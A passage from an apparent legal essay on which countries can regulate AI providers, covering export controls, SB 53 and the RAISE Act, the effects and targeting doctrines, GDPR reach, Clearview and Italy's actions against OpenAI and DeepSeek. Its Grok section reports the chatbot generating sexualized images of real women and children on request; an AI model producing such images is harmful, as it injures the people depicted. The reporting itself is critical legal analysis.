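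Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). One of the firm's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

No judge therefore decided whether API access is an export. The Commerce Department could send a similar letter to another company, which would have the same arguments and no precedent. A short shutdown may always be hard to litigate, because the provider wants its product back more than a ruling. Some providers may also cooperate before they get a letter. On the day Lutnick sent his second letter, another American developer announced that it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners at the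 government's request, and that it had told the government who those partners were.

### China's draft controls

China has proposed a different rule in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, which its commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026).

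Under the Chinese draft, a Chinese provider needs no export licence to answer Brazilian customers' questions from servers in Shanghai, but it presumably needs one to install a restricted model in a data centre in São Paulo. The American directive of June would have covered both cases, so the Chinese draft is closer than that directive to the Commerce Department's 2014 opinion.

The Chinese approach benefits the home country because the weights stay there while the company earns money abroad, but it makes foreign customers no safer from a sudden cut-off. A government with the weights and the company on its territory can always change the rule, and the commerce ministry's draft is not yet final. "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

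Open weights are the real alternative for foreigners, and the draft is fairly permissive about them. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Before the draft appeared, Woodward and Rogoyski had warned that countries treating Chinese open models as insurance against Washington are exposed if Beijing changes its mind. That risk applies to future models, since a hospital that has already downloaded a Chinese model's weights can keep running them.

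### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Export controls are a poor substitute for safety rules, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when only Americans use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading, but that the federal government could improve regulation at home without stifling competition. So far, individual states have done most of the regulating. California, where several leading providers are based, enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. New York's governor signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53.

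| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same companies |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
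| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws mainly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and a further report when it releases a new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow it, but California does not prescribe which tests a model must pass. New York's legislature had originally included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed it.

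Whether these statutes protect people abroad depends on the kind of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. The definition does not require any of the victims to be in California, so a provider that considered only American deaths in its risk assessment would be misreading it. Duties to secure the model's weights also automatically help people abroad, as do duties to publish information, because foreign regulators can read a published framework as easily as California's can.

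SB 53 does not help the patient in Brazil who receives bad advice about a medicine, because one overdose is far below the statute's threshold. Only California's attorney general can enforce the penalties, so a foreign victim or government cannot bring a claim under the statute. California may share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute does not provide for sending them to foreign regulators, so California might learn that a model nearly caused a disaster in Brazil before the Brazilian government does.

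New York also shows that a state can fall between a home and a receiving jurisdiction. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. For a San Francisco provider that serves New York banks, that is closer to a local-market rule than a home-country rule.

The federal government could end these duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. His administration sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. None of these steps cancelled SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so providers have to comply with each law until an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling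 overrides it. A federal statute with stronger duties would help users everywhere, but one that only displaced the state laws would leave foreigners who rely on American safety rules with less protection than they have now.

### The case for leaving safety to the home country

The best argument for home-country control is practical. A single set of rules for training, testing and securing a model avoids the accumulation of national laws that worries Rättzén in copyright. The home country can also check compliance properly because it can interview engineers and examine internal test results, whereas a receiving country mostly depends on documents the provider chooses to send. It is hard to see who else could enforce development duties in particular.

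The objection to relying on the home country's law is that people in the receiving country have no say in it. Brazilians cannot vote for California's legislature or for the president who appoints the Commerce Secretary. California does not impose SB 53 on anyone in Brazil, so Criddle's objection to rules imposed from abroad does not quite apply. But if Brazil gave up its own rules in favor of California's, Brazilians would live with risks that only Californians had decided to accept.

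The home country also has different incentives from the other countries where the model is used. Suppose a safeguard would cost American providers $1 billion a year and prevent $5 billion of harm, with 15% of the harm falling on Americans. A US government that counted only the effects on its own residents would compare a cost of $1 billion with a benefit of $750 million and reject the safeguard, although the world would gain $4 billion from it. Incentives differ less for the worst risks. An engineered pandemic would reach the home country too, so its government has its own good reasons to prevent one. Home-country control therefore seems most trustworthy for catastrophic risks and least trustworthy for harms that depend on local conditions, such as bad medical advice in Portuguese.

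The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on the home regulator alone. Other countries largely trusted the American authorities' certification of the plane. Two of the planes crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the United States followed two days later. Relying on American certification had not worked well, but other countries had at least kept the power to stop the plane from flying in their own airspace.

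The June directive raised a different worry, that the home country may take a model away. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. They report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, objects to reading the directive as a "kill switch" against Europe, since it may have reflected a genuine cybersecurity concern, even if the response was misguided. He is probably right about the motive, because the directive made no distinction between allies and adversaries and cut off Americans too, but the motive would have made little difference to a French hospital that lost access in the middle of a task.

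Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe spent heavily on its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States. Few countries can afford to build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the others negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own servers where they can and keep open-weight models in reserve.

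Guarantees of access would not give a receiving country influence over safety, and voluntary cooperation on testing does not either. Anthropic says the UK government's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The British government therefore knew more about the model than almost any other foreign government, but the Commerce Department's letter made no exception for Britain.

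## The country where the harm is felt

A model's bad answers can hurt people in a receiving country such as Brazil, even though the provider and its servers are often elsewhere. The effects principle gives that country a claim to regulate the provider, because it allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects inside its borders. In 1993, for example, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers that had together refused to sell certain cover to American insurers. The refusal was lawful in England but had substantial effects in the United States.

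The internet made the principle controversial. People in every country can open the same website, so perhaps every country could regulate it.

### Johnson and Post against Goldsmith

In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that law based on territory does not work online. They started from four links between place and law: a government has power over the people within its borders, what those people do mostly affects others nearby, the local community therefore has the best claim to make the rules, and travellers who cross a border know that new rules apply. Johnson and Post thought the internet was destroying all four links, because a message travels as easily to one place as to another and the sender often does not know where the reader is. In their view, a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does.

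They applied this to Minnesota, whose attorney general had claimed power over a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could use it. They replied that if access was enough, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American websites too, and every site would be under every country's law at once. They wanted governments to treat cyberspace as a separate place and, out of comity, mostly defer to the rules its users made, except where those rules damaged the vital interests of people who never went there.

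In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) argued that internet users are in real places and can defame or defraud people who never agreed to any online rules. The state where the victims live has the same interest in stopping this as it would if the fraud came by post. Goldsmith also thought that Johnson and Post relied on an outdated view that each activity had one proper governing law. By the 1990s, lawyers accepted that several states could regulate the same transaction, and that each state's rules would have side effects in the others.

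His answer to the "every law at once" objection was mostly practical. A country can usually enforce its law only against people who are present or have assets there, or when another country will extradite them or enforce the first country's judgments against them. Most website owners therefore have little to fear from most countries. Those who do business in many countries can increasingly control who receives what.

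Both sides could cite the case of CompuServe, an American online service. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute it over pornographic discussion groups. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it cut them off worldwide. The sceptics saw this as one country making rules for everybody. Goldsmith pointed out that CompuServe then gave its German users blocking software and looked for a way to filter centrally for Germany. He added that leaving the groups alone would also have had side effects across borders, because it would have harmed Germany.

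Goldsmith was right about most of what followed, but his practical reassurances are weaker for frontier models. A frontier provider has paying customers and business partners in many countries, so many governments have a way to act against it. The provider also cannot always limit a precaution to one country, especially if the precaution changes the model's weights.

### The French orders against Yahoo

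In 2000 Yahoo's American auction site listed Nazi memorabilia, which French criminal law forbids people to display. An anti-racism league and the French Union of Jewish Students sued in Paris. On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the Californian parent company, Yahoo Inc., to make the auctions inaccessible to people in France.

Yahoo objected that its servers and most of its intended audience were in the United States, where the First Amendment would prevent enforcement of the order. On 20 November, the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) rejected this objection. Gomez accepted that Yahoo generally aimed the auction site at Americans, but found that displaying the objects in France broke French law and harmed the two organisations there. He also noted that Yahoo showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it knew they were there. This last point is closer to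 targeting, which later became a separate ground.

Yahoo also said it could not tell which visitors were French. Gomez appointed three experts to check: Ben Laurie from Britain, François Wallon from France, and Vinton Cerf from the United States, according to Antiques Trade Gazette's *It is possible to censor the web, experts tell judge*. They looked at IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the network. The French association of access providers told them that 20.57% of connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French, and that its members served 87% of people who connected from home. Multiplying the remaining 79.43% of connections by 87% gives 69%, close to the experts' estimate that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users. Many of the others used multinational services such as AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia.

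Laurie and Wallon proposed asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. They thought this would raise the success rate from 70% to nearly 90%, which assumes that about two-thirds of the remaining users would tell the truth. Cerf disagreed in a separate opinion, writing that users could lie, that many would find the question intrusive, and that Yahoo would have to ask people all over the world because of a French order. At the hearing, however, he accepted the 70% estimate.

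Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay. Yahoo then asked an American court to declare the orders unenforceable.

The French court thus accepted that a company could comply by using an imperfect filter. That is sensible for auctions, because keeping most French users away from Nazi medals achieves most of the law's purpose. An imperfect filter would be much less reassuring for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one user who gets past it may be enough to cause serious harm.

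### Dow Jones v Gutnick

In October 2000 the American publisher Dow Jones put an article about Joseph Gutnick, a businessman in the Australian state of Victoria, on its website Barron's Online. Gutnick said it portrayed him as a money launderer, and sued for defamation in Victoria. Dow Jones argued that New Jersey law should govern the case because it had published the article there, where its servers were. American law protects publishers much better than Australian law does.

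Dow Jones lost in the High Court of Australia's *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002). The main judgment reasoned as follows:

1. Defamation law protects reputation, so the wrong lies in the damage and not in the writing.
2. An article does no damage until somebody reads and understands it. Publication therefore takes two parties, one who makes the article available and one who receives it.
3. Nobody can read a web page until their computer has downloaded it. The wrong therefore ordinarily happens where the reader downloads the page, if the person it describes has a reputation there.

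The judges also doubted that a rule based on server location would be as certain as Dow Jones claimed. Dow Jones itself had proposed an exception for locations that were "adventitious or opportunistic". A publisher might choose a country because hosting there was cheap, or keep servers in two countries for safety, and a reader could not tell which server had supplied the page. Users of an AI model have the same difficulty when the provider moves requests between Virginia and Ireland.

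Gutnick was a private lawsuit, so it did not decide how far a regulator's authority extends. But the judges' reasoning was close to the effects principle. They said that activities with effects elsewhere may properly concern the legal system in each place, and that publishers need to be able to predict which laws apply but do not need there to be only one.

### How many laws a publisher must obey

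Dow Jones warned that a publisher would have to check every article against the defamation law of every country. The judges called this fear "unreal" for three reasons. A person can win substantial damages only in a place where they have a reputation. People seldom sue abroad unless the judgment will be worth something, which may depend on whether the publisher has assets they can reach. And a publisher nearly always knows whom it is writing about, so it can work out whose law to worry about. The judges left open whether the law should develop a defence for publishers who had acted reasonably by the standards of the place where they worked.

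The first two limits would also help an AI provider, but the third would help much less. Barron's chose to write about a man from Victoria, whereas users largely determine the subjects of a model's answers. A user in Texas can upload a photograph of a woman in Jakarta and ask for a sexual image of her, and the provider may not know who or where she is.

These limits make most of the possible lawsuits unattractive, but they don't determine which countries lack the right to make a rule. A regulator that wants to show it is acting within its powers needs a threshold for the effect itself, such as the one in EU competition law.

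### The qualified effects test in Intel

In 2009 the European Commission fined the American chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for using rebates and payments to keep a competitor, AMD, out of the market for computer processors. Some of the deals were with Lenovo, a Chinese company that bought the processors outside Europe for computers it made in China. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over those deals.

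The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017) rejected that argument. It confirmed that, under the "qualified effects" test, the Commission may act against conduct abroad whose effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment in Intel* (2017) explains that probable effects are enough, and that the court looks at a company's conduct as a whole. Intel could not avoid the Commission's jurisdiction by treating the Lenovo deals as a small separate matter, because they were part of a wider strategy against AMD.

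The Advocate General, who advises the court, had been more doubtful about jurisdiction over the Lenovo deals. The law firm Linklaters (2017) read the judgment as setting a very low threshold. That seems right for a company with a worldwide plan to exclude a rival, but the judgment may be less helpful against a company that does not want the harmful effect, as is usual for AI providers. EU judges later annulled the €1.06 billion fine for other reasons, but the ruling on jurisdiction stands.

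### The Grok images

In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, began letting all users generate and edit images. People uploaded ordinary photographs of women and children and told Grok to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

On 2 January 2026, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the problem. About a week later, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, under their rules on prohibited online content. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. French prosecutors added the images to a criminal investigation of X and searched its Paris offices in February.

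Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By October, Ofcom was also warning X about illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

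The European Commission told X to preserve its documents about Grok, then opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, one of which rated the spread of child abuse material as "low risk". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely connected to it. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. The EU's separate ban on AI systems that make such images took effect that week.

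Some of the newest cases were filed in the company's home country. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon used their consumer protection statutes to sue X, SpaceX and the SpaceX subsidiary, formerly called xAI, that now develops Grok. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

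Grok's safeguards have not fully worked. In January xAI restricted the images Grok would make, and said it would block some of them only in countries where they were illegal. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June. Clubic adds that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a document for its stock market listing.

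The company has mostly blamed its users. X warned in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). As an objection to jurisdiction, the argument would be that the user, not the provider, caused the harm. This is not very convincing, because Grok made the images itself. The harm was immediate, since Grok made the images within seconds of the request, and foreseeable, since the company could expect more of them after the first news reports. With thousands of victims, it was also substantial.

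Still, Grok is not a pure example of the effects principle, because X already had users in all these countries and offices in some of them. The Digital Services Act applies because X offers its service to people in the EU, so the Commission does not have to prove an effect there to have jurisdiction. A harder case would be a Texan using Grok to create an image of a woman in Jakarta. Indonesia has a good claim to protect her, but blocking Grok in Indonesia would not stop the Texan. Only a safeguard that also applies in Texas would protect her, which raises the separate problem of orders with worldwide reach.

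### Whether a risk counts as an effect

The harm in the Yahoo, Gutnick and Grok cases had already happened, and a court could identify where. Frontier safety rules usually concern a disaster that may never happen and could occur almost anywhere.

A state probably does not have to wait for damage before applying its law. In Intel, probable effects were enough. Merger regulators regularly act on predictions because they decide before the companies combine. Goldsmith cites strict conditions that the European Commission imposed on a merger of two American companies with no factories in Europe. Criminal courts have also accepted jurisdiction before any harm occurred. In 1990 the Privy Council in London held that Hong Kong could try a conspiracy formed abroad to commit a crime in Hong Kong, even if the conspirators had not yet done anything there.

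Britain's Online Safety Act already treats risk to people in Britain as a reason to apply British law to a foreign service. The Act can cover a service with few British users if people in Britain can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Other states need not accept Parliament's claim to regulate such services.

Uncertainty about where a disaster would strike does not prevent the country where the harm is felt from applying its law. Goldsmith observes that a factory cannot escape a neighbouring state's pollution law by saying that it did not know which way the wind would blow. He also imagines someone releasing a virus that destroys every Apple hard drive connected to the internet, and thinks it would be fair for Singapore to hold them liable for the damage there. He argues that foreseeability depends on what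 the person should have known, how serious the harm is and how much precautions cost. All three factors can support regulating a frontier model.

Probability is a bigger problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Brazil has about 2.6% of the world's population, so if the deaths were spread evenly, 260,000 of them would be there. Those deaths are not "probable" in the ordinary sense, but the expected loss for Brazil, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is 2,600 lives. If that many people had already died, the harm would be far more than a court would need.

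Every other country can do the same calculation. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, would expect to lose about five of them. Johnson and Post argued that online conduct affects no place in particular. Gutnick's reputation in Victoria shows that they were wrong, but their objection is much stronger when a risk falls on everybody. Such a risk would give nearly 200 countries a claim over the same laboratory, which looks a lot like the universal jurisdiction that states accept only for a short list of crimes.

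The conflict would probably be milder than in speech cases, because no government wants a pandemic and a provider can often satisfy several safety laws by following the strictest. The provider could still face incompatible tests or deadlines. The requirement of an immediate effect may also be harder to meet than it was in Intel's case. The effect on European shoppers depended on Lenovo's decisions, but Intel wanted that result. An AI provider does not want an attacker to misuse its model, and the attacker may need months of further work to cause harm.

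The possibility of a disaster is probably not enough for a country to apply its law. Its claim is much stronger if the provider already serves people there and evidence connects the model to a specific danger. Providers often produce that evidence themselves. If a company's own tests show that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the company would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

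### What the receiving country could require

The effects principle works best as a basis for duties about a model's outputs. For example, Brazil can forbid a provider from giving people in Brazil dangerous advice about medicines, because the injuries happen there and the provider can filter the answers it sends there.

A country's case for imposing duties before a model's release depends on the harm those duties are meant to prevent. If a model has already given Brazilian patients bad advice in Portuguese, Brazil has a good case for requiring tests of such advice before the next version reaches them. The case for requiring a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons rests much more on risk alone. Brazil would have a stronger case if it made that test a condition of offering the model in Brazil, because it would then be regulating activity on its territory.

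Brazil could also require reports of incidents that injured people in Brazil. A demand for the provider's whole safety framework is less connected to any particular effect, but it is a light burden. The provider can send the same document to every country that asks, so overlapping claims cause little trouble.

Development duties are the hardest to justify. Stolen weights could hurt Brazilians, but only after a thief had copied them in Virginia and somebody had used them. The judges in Gutnick noted that where the defendant acted is usually very important when a claim is about the quality of the defendant's conduct, as in negligence. They were discussing private lawsuits, but their point also suggests that California or Virginia law should govern a provider's security.

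Cross-border pollution is a useful comparison. In the first half of the twentieth century, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. The United States took the dispute to arbitration with Canada instead of applying its own law to the smelter, and in 1941 the tribunal limited how the smelter could operate. But in 2006 an American appeals court applied US environmental law to waste from the same smelter that had come down the river and was leaking in Washington State. By analogy, Brazil would have to negotiate with the United States over the locks in Virginia, but it could apply its own law once a stolen model caused harm in Brazil.

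## The market at which a service is aimed

Many laws depend on targeting, which means directing a service at the people of a particular country. They do so because a provider usually knows which countries it wants customers from, but can't know where its model will cause harm.

Targeting a country means aiming a service at its market, whereas accessibility means only that people there can reach the service, and effects concern what happens to them. A provider that advertises a medical chatbot in São Paulo targets Brazil even if nobody there is harmed. If the provider instead refuses Brazilian customers, it does not target Brazil, even if one gets in by disguising his location and the chatbot's advice injures him.

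Legislatures and courts use targeting to decide which connections to a country are strong enough to justify jurisdiction, although it is not one of the traditional grounds for jurisdiction in international law. Targeting seems fair to providers because they can choose which countries' laws to accept by choosing where to do business. It is harder to apply when a provider accepts customers from everywhere without aiming at any particular country, which is how many AI companies sell access to their models.

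### Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof

EU rules let consumers sue at home, and generally protect them from being sued elsewhere, if the trader "directs" its activities to their country. The EU's best-known test of this targeting comes from two consumer disputes. Conflict of Laws' *ECJ on Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* describes how Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a freighter voyage with a German shipping company through another firm that sold trips online. He thought the ship did not match its description, refused to board and wanted his money back. In the other case, a German called Heller found an Austrian hotel on the internet, disliked his stay and left without paying.

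The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided both cases together in 2010, in *Peter Pammer v Reederei Karl Schlüter GmbH & Co KG*. It held that a trader does not direct its business to a country merely because people there can open its website. Before any contract, it must be apparent that the trader was "minded to conclude a contract" with consumers in that country, in the words that IPPT (2011) reproduces. The CJEU gave national judges a list of signs to look for:

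- a business that is international by nature, such as tourism
- directions for reaching the trader from other countries
- a language or currency that is not usual in the trader's own country, with the option of booking in that language
- a telephone number with an international code
- payments to a search engine to bring in consumers from abroad
- a web address that does not end in the trader's own country code, such as one ending in .com
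- mentions of customers from other countries

The list is open-ended, and judges weigh the signs together. An email address or the use of the trader's usual language or currency proves little. The trader does not have to prefer one country over the others, since a hotel owner may want guests from all over Europe.

### From Zippo to Briskin

American courts use targeting to decide whether they have jurisdiction to adjudicate a case against a company from another state or country.

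In 1997 the Pennsylvania company that makes Zippo lighters sued a Californian news service called Zippo Dot Com. The judge held that Pennsylvania's courts had jurisdiction over a website's owner if the site did business with people in the state, but not if it merely displayed information. For sites in between, the judge looked at how interactive and commercial they were. Zippo Dot Com had about 3,000 subscribers in Pennsylvania, so the court had jurisdiction over it.

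The scale became less useful as nearly every website became interactive. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, began asking whether a company had "expressly aimed" its conduct at the state. In 2020 it found that a pornography site had not aimed at the United States, because the market for such material was global. On that reasoning, a company that serves all countries equally has not aimed its service at any particular one.

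The Ninth Circuit overruled that decision in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025). Briskin had used his iPhone in California to buy sportswear from a Californian retailer. The payment form carried the retailer's name, but Shopify, a Canadian company, ran it. He alleges that Shopify put tracking cookies on his phone, built a profile of him and sold it. Shopify conceded that its software could tell the phone was in California, but argued that it operated nationwide and did not care where buyers were. Only 8% of its merchants were Californian.

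The majority held that a platform aims at a state when its contacts there are deliberate, even if it seeks customers nationwide. Otherwise, a company could do business in all 50 states and escape the courts of nearly all of them. Shopify objected that people might then sue it in every state. The majority answered that this "may be true, but not unfair" if Shopify's contacts in the other states were similar.

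One judge dissented, and Goldman (2025) criticizes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*. In *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025), the law firm Wiley calls the ruling an outlier, because courts had been reluctant to find jurisdiction where a service entered a state only through a customer's own actions. The majority's view seems right for a company that knows where its users are and makes money from them, but it would be harder to justify for a company that doesn't know where they are.

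### Article 3 of the GDPR

Pammer and Briskin decide where private parties can sue. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses similar ideas to decide which foreign companies must follow a large body of public rules. It has applied since May 2018 and covers the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 3 sets its territorial reach, which a regulator can check in three steps:

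1. Does the company have an establishment in the EU, such as an office, and does it process the data "in the context of" that establishment's activities? If so, the GDPR applies wherever the servers are.
2. If not, does the processing relate to offering goods or services to people in the EU? Free services count.
3. Or does the processing relate to monitoring people's behaviour, where that behaviour takes place in the EU?

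The second step is targeting in the Pammer sense, which requires more than accessibility, as the GDPR's preamble repeats. The third step does not require the company to want any European customers.

The leading case on the first step is Google Spain, which the CJEU decided in 2014 under the GDPR's predecessor. Searches for Mario Costeja González's name returned links to 1998 newspaper notices about the auction of his property to recover debts, and he wanted Google to remove the links. Google argued that its American parent company ran the search engine and that its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The CJEU held that the two activities were inextricably linked, because the advertising made the search engine profitable and appeared on the same page as the results. European law therefore applied, but there was a separate dispute over how far outside Europe Google had to remove links.

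An AI provider with a sales office in Paris is in much the same position. The subscriptions it sells there pay for the servers in Virginia that answer its French customers. It is less clear whether the office also brings the model's training under the GDPR. The subscriptions help pay for training too, but if that were enough, one small office could bring nearly everything the company does with personal data under EU law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, warned against relying on such remote links in its 2019 guidelines.

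### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, is the main test of how far the GDPR reaches companies with no office or customers in Europe. It copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, turned the faces in them into searchable numerical codes, and sold access mostly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of a face and gets back matching photographs with links to the pages they came from. Swedish police had tried the service, but Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU. Regulators therefore relied mainly on the third step, monitoring.

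| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU penalties add up to €95.7 million. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of it, and it kept selling its product.

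Clearview AI challenged its British fine in court. Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes how the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, fined the company for adding pictures of UK residents to its database. Clearview won its initial challenge in the First-tier Tribunal in October 2023. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI* explains that the tribunal regarded Clearview's clients as the ones monitoring people, but found that Clearview's own processing was "related to" that monitoring, which brought the company within the law's territorial reach. Clearview still won because its clients were foreign governments, whose activities the tribunal placed outside the GDPR's subject matter.

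The regulator appealed and won in October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal upheld the finding on territory, for different reasons, and reversed the finding on subject matter. According to EM Law (2025), a private company does not gain a state's immunity by selling to foreign police. The Upper Tribunal also read "monitoring" broadly, to include automated data collection without any human "watchfulness", according to Legal IT Insider's *Clearview AI's UK ruling*.

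The British fine was still not final when Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reviewed the case in March 2026. The Upper Tribunal had sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules, then in December 2025 gave the company permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction.

The broad reading of "monitoring" matters to AI developers because they, like Clearview, copy much of the web. But scraping for training is a weaker case of monitoring, since developers collect text mainly to train a model, while Clearview collects photographs to identify the people in them. A closer parallel would be an American insurer that uses a frontier model to build profiles of people in Leeds from their social media posts. The model's provider might then be supplying a tool for monitoring, as Clearview did, though unlike Clearview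 it would not have gathered the data itself.

### Italy's actions against OpenAI and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had no EU establishment then, so any national authority in the EU could act. On 20 March a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children from using it.

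OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after making changes:

- It published more about its use of personal data in training.
- It gave people across Europe a form for objecting to that use.
- It let people ask for the deletion of false information about themselves, though it said it could not correct the errors.
- It made Italian users confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

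None of this required new weights. The age check came closest to a safety measure, and it relied on users telling the truth.

The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the authority found that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for the training and was not open enough with users. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

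A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) stresses that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had taken over its European services in February 2024, months before the decision, so the case belonged to the Irish authority.

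PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) describes the outcome as a structural weakness in European enforcement. It is awkward that a company can launch without a European office, break the rules, and then move the case by opening one. But the ruling left OpenAI subject to EU law and settled only which EU country should apply it.

The Garante moved faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, whether they trained on it and whether they kept it in China. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but many people in Italy could still use the website, and anyone could download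 the model's weights.

DeepSeek's answer was weak under Pammer, because a developer chooses the countries in which an app store offers its app. The order still did not change the model. Italy's consumer protection authority got more from DeepSeek in January 2026, when it closed a separate investigation after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers.

The different results probably have more to do with money than with law. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and made changes within a month. Clearview had no European revenue to lose, so it could ignore the fines.

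### The studios' suit against MiniMax

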